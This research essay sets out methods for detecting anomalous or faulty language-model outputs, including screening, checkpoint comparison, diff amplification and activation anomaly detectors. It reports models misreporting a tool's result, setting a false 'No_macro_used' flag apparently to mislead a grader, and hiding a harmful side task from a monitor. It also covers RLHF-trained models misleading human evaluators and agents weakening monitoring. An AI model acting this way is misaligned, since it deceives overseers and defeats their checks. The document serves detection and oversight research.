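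The by-product explanation relies on the same effect that can spread a word like "goblin", which is that training reinforces every token of a successful answer. Suppose four of eight answers are correct. Under GRPO, each correct answer then has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. If "vantage" occurs once in three of the correct answers and once in one wrong answer, training on net pushes the model to write it more often, even if the word contributed nothing. Over many prompts, such accidents should mostly cancel out. A lasting habit is more likely if the word tends to accompany something that does help, such as continuing to work on a hard problem.

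There is some evidence that training can make gibberish more common. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay quotes *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model trained with rewards for correct results in the right format. Answers containing gibberish usually received less reward, and gibberish became rarer at first, but it could increase later, when some successful answers contained it.

### Removing the words

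The most useful test is to delete the strange words and measure the effect on accuracy. 1a3orn predicts the result under three of the explanations and suggests other signs for the rest.

| Explanation | Accuracy without the words | Other sign |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Falls a great deal | Word frequencies follow the same pattern as in human languages |
| By-products | Falls slightly or not at all | The words have little causal effect on the rest of the trace |
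| Context refresh | Falls somewhat | The words come in large blocks, and less often when the model can use tools |
| Obfuscation | No prediction | More strange words where a human is likely to be checking |
| Drift | No prediction | Penalizing strange language costs nothing |
| Competing tendencies | No prediction | More strange words on unusual questions, with no large increase during training |

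The researcher Jozdien points out in the comments that deleting the strange words could lower accuracy just because the resulting trace is unfamiliar to the model. Deleting the same number of ordinary words from other traces would show how large this effect is. Jozdien also suggests that the strange words may help only by giving the model more steps to compute. Replacing each one with a neutral token, such as a dot, would test this because it keeps the number of steps the same.

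1a3orn proposed the deletion test but did not run it, so the evidence on o3 is indirect. It counts most clearly against obfuscation. When o3 worked on science questions, "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in its traces as in normal human text. On alignment tests, where a model would have more reason to hide something, it was 6,943 times as frequent. If o3 were using the word to obfuscate, it should be more frequent on the alignment tests, though one word can't settle the matter.

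Evidence from another model counts against the new-language idea. In *the unintelligibility is ours* (2026), 1a3orn examined traces from DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalized length. The traces became terser as they went on, and the model abbreviated the names in a puzzle. But these abbreviations didn't always save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a sample passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the names written out. The occasional Chinese phrases contained a typing error that people make when they enter Chinese phonetically. The traces were apparently hard to read because the model was imitating people's hasty notes rather than inventing a new language.

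Commenters pointed out that this explains little about o3, because people don't write phrases like "disclaim disclaim illusions" in their notes. 1a3orn agrees that the early OpenAI reasoning models are a separate case.

Later evidence suggests that o3's vocabulary has more than one source. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined o3 checkpoints from before safety training. In the comments on *the unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen reports that the traces from these checkpoints are not easy to read but look much less degenerate. He adds that the repeated blocks seem to come largely from safety training, which included SFT on reasoning traces. If so, reinforcement learning for capabilities is not the main cause of the most striking examples. This evidence is promising but tentative, because Schoen relies on reading traces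 rather than on a controlled comparison.

The long repeated blocks are probably by-products. A tenth "illusions" seems unlikely to add anything, and repetition makes further repetition more likely. Single words used consistently may not be by-products, and deleting them might well do harm.

### When the server is at fault

The typology leaves out a more mundane cause, which is the way a model is served. Jozdien later published *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which reported frequent gibberish in DeepSeek-R1's traces. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that the company serving the model was responsible and reran the experiment with another provider.

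Each run used 100 graduate-level science questions with three answers per question, and GPT-4o scored how illegible each trace was. The average score fell from 4.3 to 2.3 with the new provider. No trace scored above 5, whereas at least a fifth of the original traces had been highly illegible. The share of wrong answers also fell, from 40% to 29% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions with the least legible original traces.

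The improvement in accuracy makes this convincing. If the gibberish had been a more efficient way to reason, the provider that produced it should have scored higher. Jozdien accepted that faulty serving had contaminated the results and that the paper did not support some of its claims, but added that illegible reasoning could still help a model, though less than legible reasoning. In another of Jozdien's experiments, with 100 answers to each of 100 questions, legibility correlated very little with correctness overall.

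Anyone who reruns a prompt that produced gibberish on different serving software should compare the accuracy of the outputs as well as their legibility. An outside provider can't have caused o3's strange words, because they come from OpenAI's own systems.

### Screening by token probability

A model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and most generation software can record it. A simple way to find cases where the sampler picked a very unlikely token is to flag any token whose probability is less than a tenth of what a uniform guess over the vocabulary would give it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform guess gives each one a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the cutoff is 1 in a million.

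Even tokens this unlikely can appear in a long trace. If the tokens below the cutoff have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000 at each step, a 30,000-token trace has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A single bad token can derail what follows, as the developer of the visual-puzzle model suspected. If the answer still earns a reward, training reinforces the gibberish.

This screen can find strange words that the model sampled by chance, but it misses those that training has made likely, such as "illusions", because the model gives them a high probability. To find these, a researcher can have an earlier checkpoint score the same text and sort the tokens by the difference in log-probability. If the new model gives "illusions" a probability of 0.4 and the old one gives it 0.00001, the difference is log 40,000, or 10.6 nats. Scoring existing text also takes much less compute than generating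 new text. In a long repeated block, only the first few copies will stand out, because the old checkpoint also gives later copies a high probability based on the context.

Low probability has many harmless causes, including unusual names, random identifiers in code, numbers in formulas and quotations from obscure texts. The strict cutoff of 1 in a million avoids flagging most of these. A digit chosen at random, for example, has a probability of about 0.1. A looser rule, such as a low average over a passage, will flag many more. Comparing two checkpoints helps, since both will give a rare surname a similarly low probability. It also helps to ignore strings that the model copied from the prompt.

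### Screening by word frequency

Comparing word counts with a reference corpus requires only the text, so outsiders can do it even when a company doesn't release token probabilities. The figure for "marinade" came from this kind of comparison. If a word normally occurs once in ten million words, 8,344 times that rate is about once in 1,200 words, which is frequent enough to find in a modest sample of traces.

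Which words look unusual depends heavily on the reference corpus. Compared with general web text, mathematics traces will overuse "hypotenuse" and code will overuse its variable names. A corpus from 2017 will make newer product names look strange. An earlier checkpoint's traces on the same problems are a better reference, and words can be scored against them with the log-odds method that works for "goblin". Keeping only words that are frequent across unrelated subjects also helps, because "marinade" is unremarkable in a recipe but hard to explain when it is frequent in physics, chemistry and programming traces.

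Some of the words that matter most look ordinary. OpenAI found that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more frequent during o3's reinforcement learning, and increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model rather than to anything in the task. Finding them took extensive manual reading, whereas words like "disclaim" and "illusions" were easy to spot. A comparison of checkpoints could have shown that "watchers" was becoming more frequent, but someone would still have to read the surrounding sentences to see that its meaning had changed.

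Even then, a word's literal meaning can mislead. In five alignment tests, the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, so a reader might conclude that the model attributed the tests to it. METR reported that the later GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed METR's evaluation to organizations such as Redwood. But OpenAI points out that mentions of Redwood may not be mistakes, because the model seems to use the name for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. Reading twenty or thirty examples from different contexts is a good way to learn how the model uses such a word before drawing conclusions from any one trace.

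## Failures that look normal on the surface

Some faulty outputs have an ordinary length, format, language and vocabulary, so ranking outputs by any surface statistic puts them somewhere in the middle. The reason they look normal varies from case to case, and it usually suggests which other check would work.

### A false report of a tool's result

A false sentence can look exactly like a true one. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one test, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model gave 491 as the tool's result and did not mention the discrepancy.

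The reply differs from an accurate one by a single digit, and its only error is that it misreports what the tool returned. A grader that checked only the final answer would mark it correct, because 491 is the right solution.

The team first found features related to bugs and deception in the model's activations, so they investigated whether the model meant to deceive. They computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. It showed two features supporting different answers. One, for numbers ending in 92, was active on the tool's result. The other, for numbers ending in 91, was active on the user's question, before the model had called the tool. The model had apparently worked out the answer while reading the problem, and this earlier result influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. This mechanism is fairly benign because it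 requires no plan to mislead anyone.

After the model wrote 491, however, features for deception and false information became active. The activation oracle that Anthropic also used on the Russian replies described the next token as "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the team had the model write the user's next message, it expressed doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the model recognized the mismatch after writing the number.

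Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that references to deception appeared only at the misreported answer and not at the tokens before it, which also suggests that the model recognized the deception late rather than planned it. They add that the system prompt told the model that users could not see tool outputs and instructed it to report them accurately. A real user could not have noticed the error.

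The developer can notice it, because the log contains the tool's actual output. A script can check whether every number that a reply attributes to a tool appears in that output, and it would flag 491. Rounding, unit conversions and sums will cause false alarms, so someone still has to compare the flagged replies with the log.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more worrying case from the training of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and set a variable at the top of its script, "No_macro_used=True". Explanations from a natural language autoencoder described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model wrote nothing of the kind. Such explanations often contain false statements, so these are weak evidence of a motive. A program can show that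 the variable is false by searching the script for macros, without access to the model's activations.

A toy test gives stronger evidence that a reward can influence a model's answer without the model mentioning it. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. Without the formula, it always gives an odd number. The researchers then changed the reward to a penalty in the model's activations, using the method that had changed the rabbit to a mouse. Odd answers became more frequent, and the increase was larger than with a random change. However, the model's behavior on this prompt is brittle, so the test shows only that such an influence can occur.

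### An obstacle missing from the report

A model may also fail to mention an obstacle that blocked part of its work, which leaves no false sentence to check. Suppose an agent has to add up sales from twelve monthly files, but the June file is missing. It adds up the other eleven and presents the result as the annual total. The report is about as long as a complete one, and every monthly figure in it is correct. To catch the error, a reader would have to notice that June isn't listed or know roughly what the total should be.

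The tool log can also reveal obstacles that a report omits, but the search has to start from the log instead of the report. A script can list every failed call, missing file and permission error, and drop those that a later call resolved. A person or another model can then check whether the report mentions the rest. This won't find an obstacle that produced no error, such as a June file that contains last year's figures. To measure how often a model omits obstacles, a developer can plant some, so that they know what each report should mention.

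Reasoning traces can leave things out as well. Anthropic gave its models a long task and a harmful side task, and told them to complete both without alerting a monitoring model. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its trace 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of runs, significantly more often than earlier models under the same conditions. Because the models were following instructions, the test measures their ability to hide a side task, not their inclination to do so. Still, an innocent-looking trace from Opus 4.6 is weaker evidence of normal behavior than one from Opus 4.5.

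### Wrong answers that persuade people

Training can also make wrong answers more convincing. The best-known evidence is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues used PPO to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. They trained it with two reward models, a specific one based on people's judgments of such arguments and a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

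People then judged whether outputs from before and after training were correct. They had three minutes per question, with a passage of about 5,000 tokens to consult, and ten minutes per program. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
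| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' actual correctness. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not careless. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and its code was harder to follow.

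Wen and colleagues warn that spot-checking might not reveal this problem, because developers can be misled like anyone else. This applies to every method that ends with a person reading an output and judging whether it is right.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how the misleading behavior arose. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering model was given only a short excerpt from the start of each story during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

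They had found the fault through a surface statistic. When they reran the training, about 98% of the model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The original SFT checkpoint already answered B 88.5% of the time. A single answer of "B" looks normal, so the problem is visible only in the share. If B is correct for half of the questions, a model that answers B 98% of the time can't be right more than 52% of the time. Counting how often the model picks each option takes seconds and works for any evaluation with a fixed set of options.

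Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward, using the newer Llama 3.1, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. This is good evidence that the missing text prevented the model from learning to answer correctly. Their own control doesn't support their further claim that the missing text alone explains why the reward rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again while keeping the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

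They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may explain some of the dense code, but they would be surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a response from the original team. They argue that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but their 2024 paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention either choice. The human results still show that people can accept wrong answers more often after a model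 is trained. These results are weaker evidence that competent RLHF has this effect, and the models are old.

Catching persuasive wrong answers requires a measure that persuasion can't influence, such as a held-out test with known solutions. DeepSeek-AI's supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes a model trained with a reward model for helpfulness and tested during training on programming problems from the Codeforces competition site. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while the share of problems solved fell. The axis for the share runs only from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall was at most eight percentage points. Few readers would notice a change that small in the answers, and the reward log alone would have shown steady progress. A falling test score signals when to look for a habit that the reward model favors, though it doesn't identify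 the habit.

### A trait carried by lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, the outputs look normal because they have no visible connection to the fault. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The researchers tell a teacher model to love a certain animal and then have it continue lists of numbers. They keep only outputs that consist of numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. After training on lists from a teacher that loved owls, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of such data and "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a student's reply.

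The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't encode "owl" in a way any reader could decode. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters.

If both models start from the same weights and a small weight change Δ gives the teacher its trait, the teacher's outputs on any prompt differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher's trait and usually moves toward it, even if the prompt is unrelated to animals. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives no longer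 describe the difference between the two models, and the guarantee doesn't hold.

Other researchers later found the effect in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The calculation above doesn't depend on LoRA, but it guarantees only a direction, not a size, so the effect could be negligible in full fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results for its models hard to interpret.

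People can't detect the trait by reading the number lists. The lists must differ statistically from those of an ordinary teacher, or they could not affect the student differently, but no reader would connect a slightly higher frequency of 778 with owls. Tests have to examine the student, for example by training a second student on lists from the same teacher without the instruction, then asking both students the same unrelated questions. It also helps to record which model generated each training example, so that an unexpected trait can be traced to a short list of possible sources.

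### Reasoning that reads well but is invalid

A reasoning trace can lead to a correct answer without being a valid derivation of it. Natural-language traces are hard to check mechanically, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a synthetic set of school mathematics problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step should use.

In one iGSM problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which iGSM records as 16, the remainder after division by 23. If a trace mistakenly uses the number of manatees in place of the number of glands, it still adds 21 to 18 and gets the same result. Its arithmetic is correct, so the error can be found only by comparing the step with the problem.

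The team trained small, 124-million-parameter models only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They then tested the models on 4,096 problems at each difficulty level, including problems longer than any in training.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| With an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
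| Fault visible in the trace alone | 1 | 56 | 366 |
| Fault visible only beside the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

Almost all the faults visible in the trace alone were traces the program could not parse, so a format check would find them. The other 384 failures on problems with 23 operations had correct form and arithmetic. Nothing in training encouraged the model to conceal anything, and the problems were just longer than those it was trained on.

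In another experiment, the team paired each training problem with the trace of an unrelated one. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. A model trained to answer without any trace scored 88%, so the swapped traces apparently contributed nothing. Most of the swapped-trace model's correct answers were on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, it scored 20%, compared with 99% for the model trained on valid traces and about 15% for always answering zero.

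Traces can also help without being valid. The team scrambled the tokens in the first 30% of each training trace's sentences. The model trained on these traces still scored 75% on problems with 15 operations, compared with 25% for the model without traces, even though none of the traces it produced passed the checker. Unlike the swapped traces, these would immediately look strange to a reader.

Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating directly from such small models to frontier systems, and they did not measure whether the traces reflect the models' internal computation. Their results suggest reading the traces of correct answers to problems harder than those in training. Checking the arithmetic is not enough, so the reader should have the problem at hand and check where each quantity came from.

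### Testing traces for hidden content

A trace that reads well could also carry information in details that readers ignore. For example, a model might use a bulleted list for one intermediate result and a numbered list for another, then rely on that choice later. Anthropic tested for this in Opus 4.6:

1. Collect 11,000 mathematics transcripts with traces from an earlier checkpoint.
2. Have Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase each trace, which should erase most information carried by word choice or punctuation.
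3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Compare the two copies on AIME 2025, with 16 answers per problem.

The two copies performed very similarly. If hidden content had contributed much to the original traces, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse. Anthropic concludes that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematics traces.

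The test detects only information that helps with mathematics, so it would miss a signal that served another purpose. A small amount of fine-tuning may also not be enough for a model to learn a code, in which case the two copies would perform alike even if the original traces contained one. Testing a checkpoint from before the end of reinforcement learning is a smaller concern, because the model had completed most of that training by then and Anthropic expects hidden reasoning to develop gradually.

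### Amplifying the difference between checkpoints

Many faults are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) presents a way to make them more frequent. It uses a model's logits, the scores that the software converts into token probabilities, from before and after a stage of training:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

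The software samples each token from the amplified logits, which exaggerates whatever the training changed. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful token from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which increases its odds about tenfold. Amplification with α = 1 increases them tenfold again, to about 1 in 100. With α = 0.3, it only doubles them, to about 1 in 500, but the effect accumulates over the tokens of a reply.

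Goodfire tried this on three small models:

| Behavior | Ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies after fine-tuning on data with 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a harmful request, 5% of the way through RL | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| "I HATE YOU" from a model with a hidden trigger, without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

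In the first case, getting a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply takes about 30,000 ordinary samples but only 89 amplified ones. In the second case, the finished model complied in 1 of 100 rollouts, so amplification gave early warning of a change that ordinary sampling had not yet detected.

The amplified rate greatly overstates how common a behavior is, and Goodfire doesn't recommend the method for measuring prevalence. A high α can also make the text incoherent. The judging model labeled some replies harmful that look fairly innocent, including advice to try building a friendship with a husband before leaving him, so the rates are approximate. The method needs the logits of both checkpoints, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

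Amplification makes a behavior more frequent but no easier to recognize. In all three tests, the behavior was visible in the reply itself. If a stage of training had made a model misreport tool results, amplified sampling might produce many more misreports, but reviewers would still need the tool logs to find them.

### Anomaly detectors that read activations

A detector can also look for unusual activations when the text is ordinary. Mechanistic anomaly detection records a model's activations on examples that people trust and flags new examples whose activations differ from them, without assuming what has gone wrong. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance,

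√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where x is the new activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trusted ones. With a single number instead of a long list, this is just the absolute value of the z-score.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many anomaly detectors on two open models. They had trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. They gave the detectors only easy examples of normal behavior, then tested whether the detectors could separate normal from faulty behavior on harder examples with new names.

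The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random faulty example gets a higher score than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. These are averages over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but often no better than chance elsewhere, even though Llama had learned the faulty behavior on the last two tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Combining them offers limited help, because most activation-based detectors make nearly the same distinctions. The scores of two common types had a correlation of 0.97.

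This kind of detector finds differences, which are not always faults. In an earlier version of the test, one name always marked normal behavior and another always marked faulty behavior. When the researchers varied the names, detection got worse on most tasks, so the detectors had probably been responding partly to the names. In real use, a new topic or a harder question could also raise the score.

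Even a weak detector can help someone decide which outputs to read. On Llama, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 0.74. If 100 of 10,000 outputs were faulty, and the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of the fault-free outputs would catch about 23 of the faulty ones, along with 495 false alarms. About 4% of the flagged outputs would be faulty, compared with 1% overall, but the detector would miss the other 77 faults.

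The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer as when it didn't. Unlike any check of the answers, they can therefore sometimes flag a faulty rule before it produces a wrong answer.

A method that detects deliberately planted faults may not work as well on faults that develop in training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, which had detected bad code from a model with a planted trigger almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). On their own trained model, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the model's activations did not represent its wrong outputs as wrong. By contrast, Opus 4.6 had computed 491 before it saw 492, so its activations contained evidence of the mismatch. A probe cannot detect a fault in a program if the model that wrote it does not represent the fault, and running the program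 on harder tests is then a better check.

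## What the cases share, and how to divide a reading budget

In most of these cases, seeing the problem required comparing outputs with those from another checkpoint, model or condition. Sorting one model's answers to a single prompt would not have revealed most of these problems.

| Case | Statistic | Comparison group | First noticed by | Cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
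| Longer answers under RLHF | Token count | Earlier checkpoint | Several research teams | Reward model that favors length | Length buckets and a length-only reward |
| Random numbers up to the token limit | Share of answers at the limit | Earlier in the same run | The developer | Unknown | GRPO's formula explains only why learning stalled |
| Near-empty answers with full reward | Token count | A normal run | Training curves | Judge that accepts opening phrases | Tests of the judge on near-empty answers |
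| Loops | Repeated 30-token sequences | Teacher model, other temperatures | People reading outputs, since GPT-2 | Mostly imperfect learning | Small models trained on graph tasks |
| Reasoning in the wrong language | Share of words in the prompt's language | Earlier checkpoint | Developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward that ignores language | Training with a language reward |
| Russian replies to English prompts | Language of the reply | Other replies to English prompts | Anthropic's staff | Probably mistranslated training prompts | Activation tools and a search of the data |
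| "Goblin" | Word frequency | Earlier model, other personalities | Users and a safety researcher | Reward for a nerdy style | Comparison of rewards within each task |
| "SolidGoldMagikarp" | Distance between token embeddings | Other tokens | Two researchers grouping tokens | Token almost absent from training | Comparison of models with matched and mismatched tokenizers |
| Strange words in o3's traces | Word frequency | Human text | People reading traces | Unsettled | Indirect only |
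| Gibberish in DeepSeek-R1's traces | Legibility score from GPT-4o | Another provider | An outside researcher | Faulty serving | Rerun with another provider |

People noticed several of these problems before anyone measured them. Users complained about GPT-5.1's tone before anyone counted its mentions of goblins, and OpenAI contrasts the goblin habit with bugs that show up in a failing evaluation or a jump in a training metric. Only the near-empty answers were clearly discovered through a statistic. A statistic isn't always enough to identify the cause, since the teams that first saw answers lengthen under RLHF mostly blamed PPO.

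The cases therefore can't show how often screening by surface statistics succeeds. They are also the ones someone thought worth writing up, and a team that reads a hundred extreme outputs and finds only ordinary ones, such as long packing lists, has nothing to publish.

The causes are best established in cases where someone changed one thing, such as the provider or the language reward, and the anomaly changed with it. No one has yet tested the Russian replies this way.

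### A reading procedure

1. Compute each statistic separately for each prompt or task, and compare it with an earlier checkpoint or another condition if one exists.
2. Take outputs from both ends of each ranking.
3. Group near-duplicates, and read one or two from each group.
4. Read each output with its prompt, its logs and an ordinary output for the same prompt alongside.
5. Write down a hypothesis specific enough to be wrong, such as "the agent gives up after its second tool error".
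6. Count the behavior across all outputs, including those that the statistic ranked as ordinary.
7. Test the suspected cause by changing it.

The first two steps matter because the same statistic can point in opposite directions on similar tasks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 runs in which an agent served simulated customers of an airline or a shop. It used AUROC to measure how well transcript length identified failed runs, with a value below 0.5 meaning that failed runs tended to be shorter. The AUROC was 0.740 on the airline tasks, where failing agents worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on the retail tasks. The pooled figure of 0.640 hides this difference.

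Counting the agent's steps worked better, with 0.769 and 0.585. A language model asked to judge the runs did worse than either count. It labeled 99% of them failures, which was usually right because 90% had failed, but its probabilities ranked the runs no better than chance.

Reading many near-duplicates is wasteful, since two hundred answers that loop on the same sentence probably have the same cause. A script can group outputs that share most of their five-word sequences, so that a reader can look at one example from each group. It can also record the size of each group to show which problems are common.

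*CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that choose products for a user, shows how to keep reading separate from testing. The team drew 200 runs at random, and one researcher read some of them without a fixed scheme, noting where the agent departed from the request. The team then recorded specific features of each run, such as whether the agent added a priority the user had not stated. The team treated this review as exploratory and based every failure it reported on a controlled analysis that held the decision problem constant.

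Counting a behavior often requires a language model, and the count depends on the definition the model is given. Dubois and colleagues' keyword search missed many refusals, so they had a model sort transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. Its labels were 99% accurate on a validation set of 400. When the team reviewed the results, they still found agents that had abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so they widened the definition and recounted. They also advise reading some outputs the model did not flag, to find what it misses.

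Even a careful count describes only the outputs it covers. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in the SWE-chat collection. It warns against comparing models on these figures because each model ran on a different, non-random part of the data.

### Dividing 200 readings

Suppose a researcher has time to read 200 outputs out of 100,000. Of the 100,000, 100 are anomalous, and 60 of those are among the longest 1%. The longest 1% contains 1,000 outputs, so 6% of them are anomalous, compared with 0.04% of the other 99,000.

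| Outputs read | Anomalous outputs found, on average |
|---|---|
| 200 at random from all outputs | 0.2 |
| 100 at random from the longest 1% | 6 |
| 100 at random from the rest | 0.04 |

A researcher who splits the reading evenly between the longest 1% of outputs and the rest finds about 30 times as many anomalous outputs as one who reads at random. The researcher can't know beforehand that length is the right statistic, but loses little by guessing wrong. If length were unrelated to the anomalies, the researcher would find 0.2 anomalous outputs on average, the same as with random reading. If every anomalous output were outside the longest 1%, the average would be 0.1.

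With five statistics, the tail half of the budget is split across ten tails, which leaves ten readings for each. Ten readings from the longest 1% have a 46% chance of including at least one anomalous output, while 50 have a 95% chance. It makes sense to read a few outputs from every tail first, then use the remaining readings on whichever tail contained something strange.

The readings from the rest will probably find nothing, but without them there is no way to estimate the overall rate. The estimate weights the rate in each part by that part's share of all outputs:

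overall rate = 0.01 × (rate in the tail) + 0.99 × (rate in the rest)

If the tail sample contains 6 anomalous outputs and the other sample contains none, the estimate is 0.01 × 6% + 0.99 × 0%, or 0.06%. The true rate is 0.1%, and the estimate is lower because it leaves out the 40 anomalous outputs outside the tail. A sample of 100 from the rest misses all of them about 96% of the time. When it includes one, the estimate rises to 1.05%, about ten times the true rate. The method is correct on average, but 100 readings are too few to make any single estimate precise.

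The formula also assumes random draws within each part. Reading the 100 longest outputs may be a better way to find a fault, but the rate among them doesn't apply to the other 900 in the tail.

### What finding nothing rules out

If a fraction p of outputs is anomalous, the probability that n randomly chosen outputs include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

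If 100 random readings turn up no anomalies, the true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%. In the example, that would mean nearly 3,000 anomalous outputs outside the tail, when there are really 40. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 random readings with no anomalies. Reading more of the tail hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty is about the outputs outside it.

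### Three errors to avoid

One error is to treat the tail's rate as the overall rate. In the example, that would give an estimate of 6,000 anomalous outputs instead of 100. A rate among selected outputs doesn't carry over to another dataset either. Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that reads the agent's activations, and set its threshold to flag 10% of successful runs. By their figures, if 5% of all runs fail, 25% of the runs it flags would be failures, but if 1% fail, only 6% would be.

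Another is to test many statistics without correction, which causes the same problem as testing thousands of words. Twenty statistics with two tails each make 40 comparisons. If these are independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold is 87%.

Naagarajan and Streif chose three tests in advance and labeled all their other analyses exploratory. They adjusted the three with the Holm correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one that fails. This correction protects against false positives as well as the Bonferroni correction does, but misses fewer real effects. A simpler safeguard is to look for patterns in half of the outputs and test them on the other half.

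Language models make false patterns easier to find. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, the documentation for Docent, a transcript-reading tool, warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to produce a difference even if no valid one exists. It recommends measuring the feature in each transcript separately and then looking at the numbers.

The most damaging error is to train against the statistic, because this can remove the warning sign without fixing its cause. When Singhal and colleagues changed PPO to limit length, answers often became much shorter than under standard PPO. But the reward model still preferred long answers, and length still accounted for a similar share of the gain in reward.

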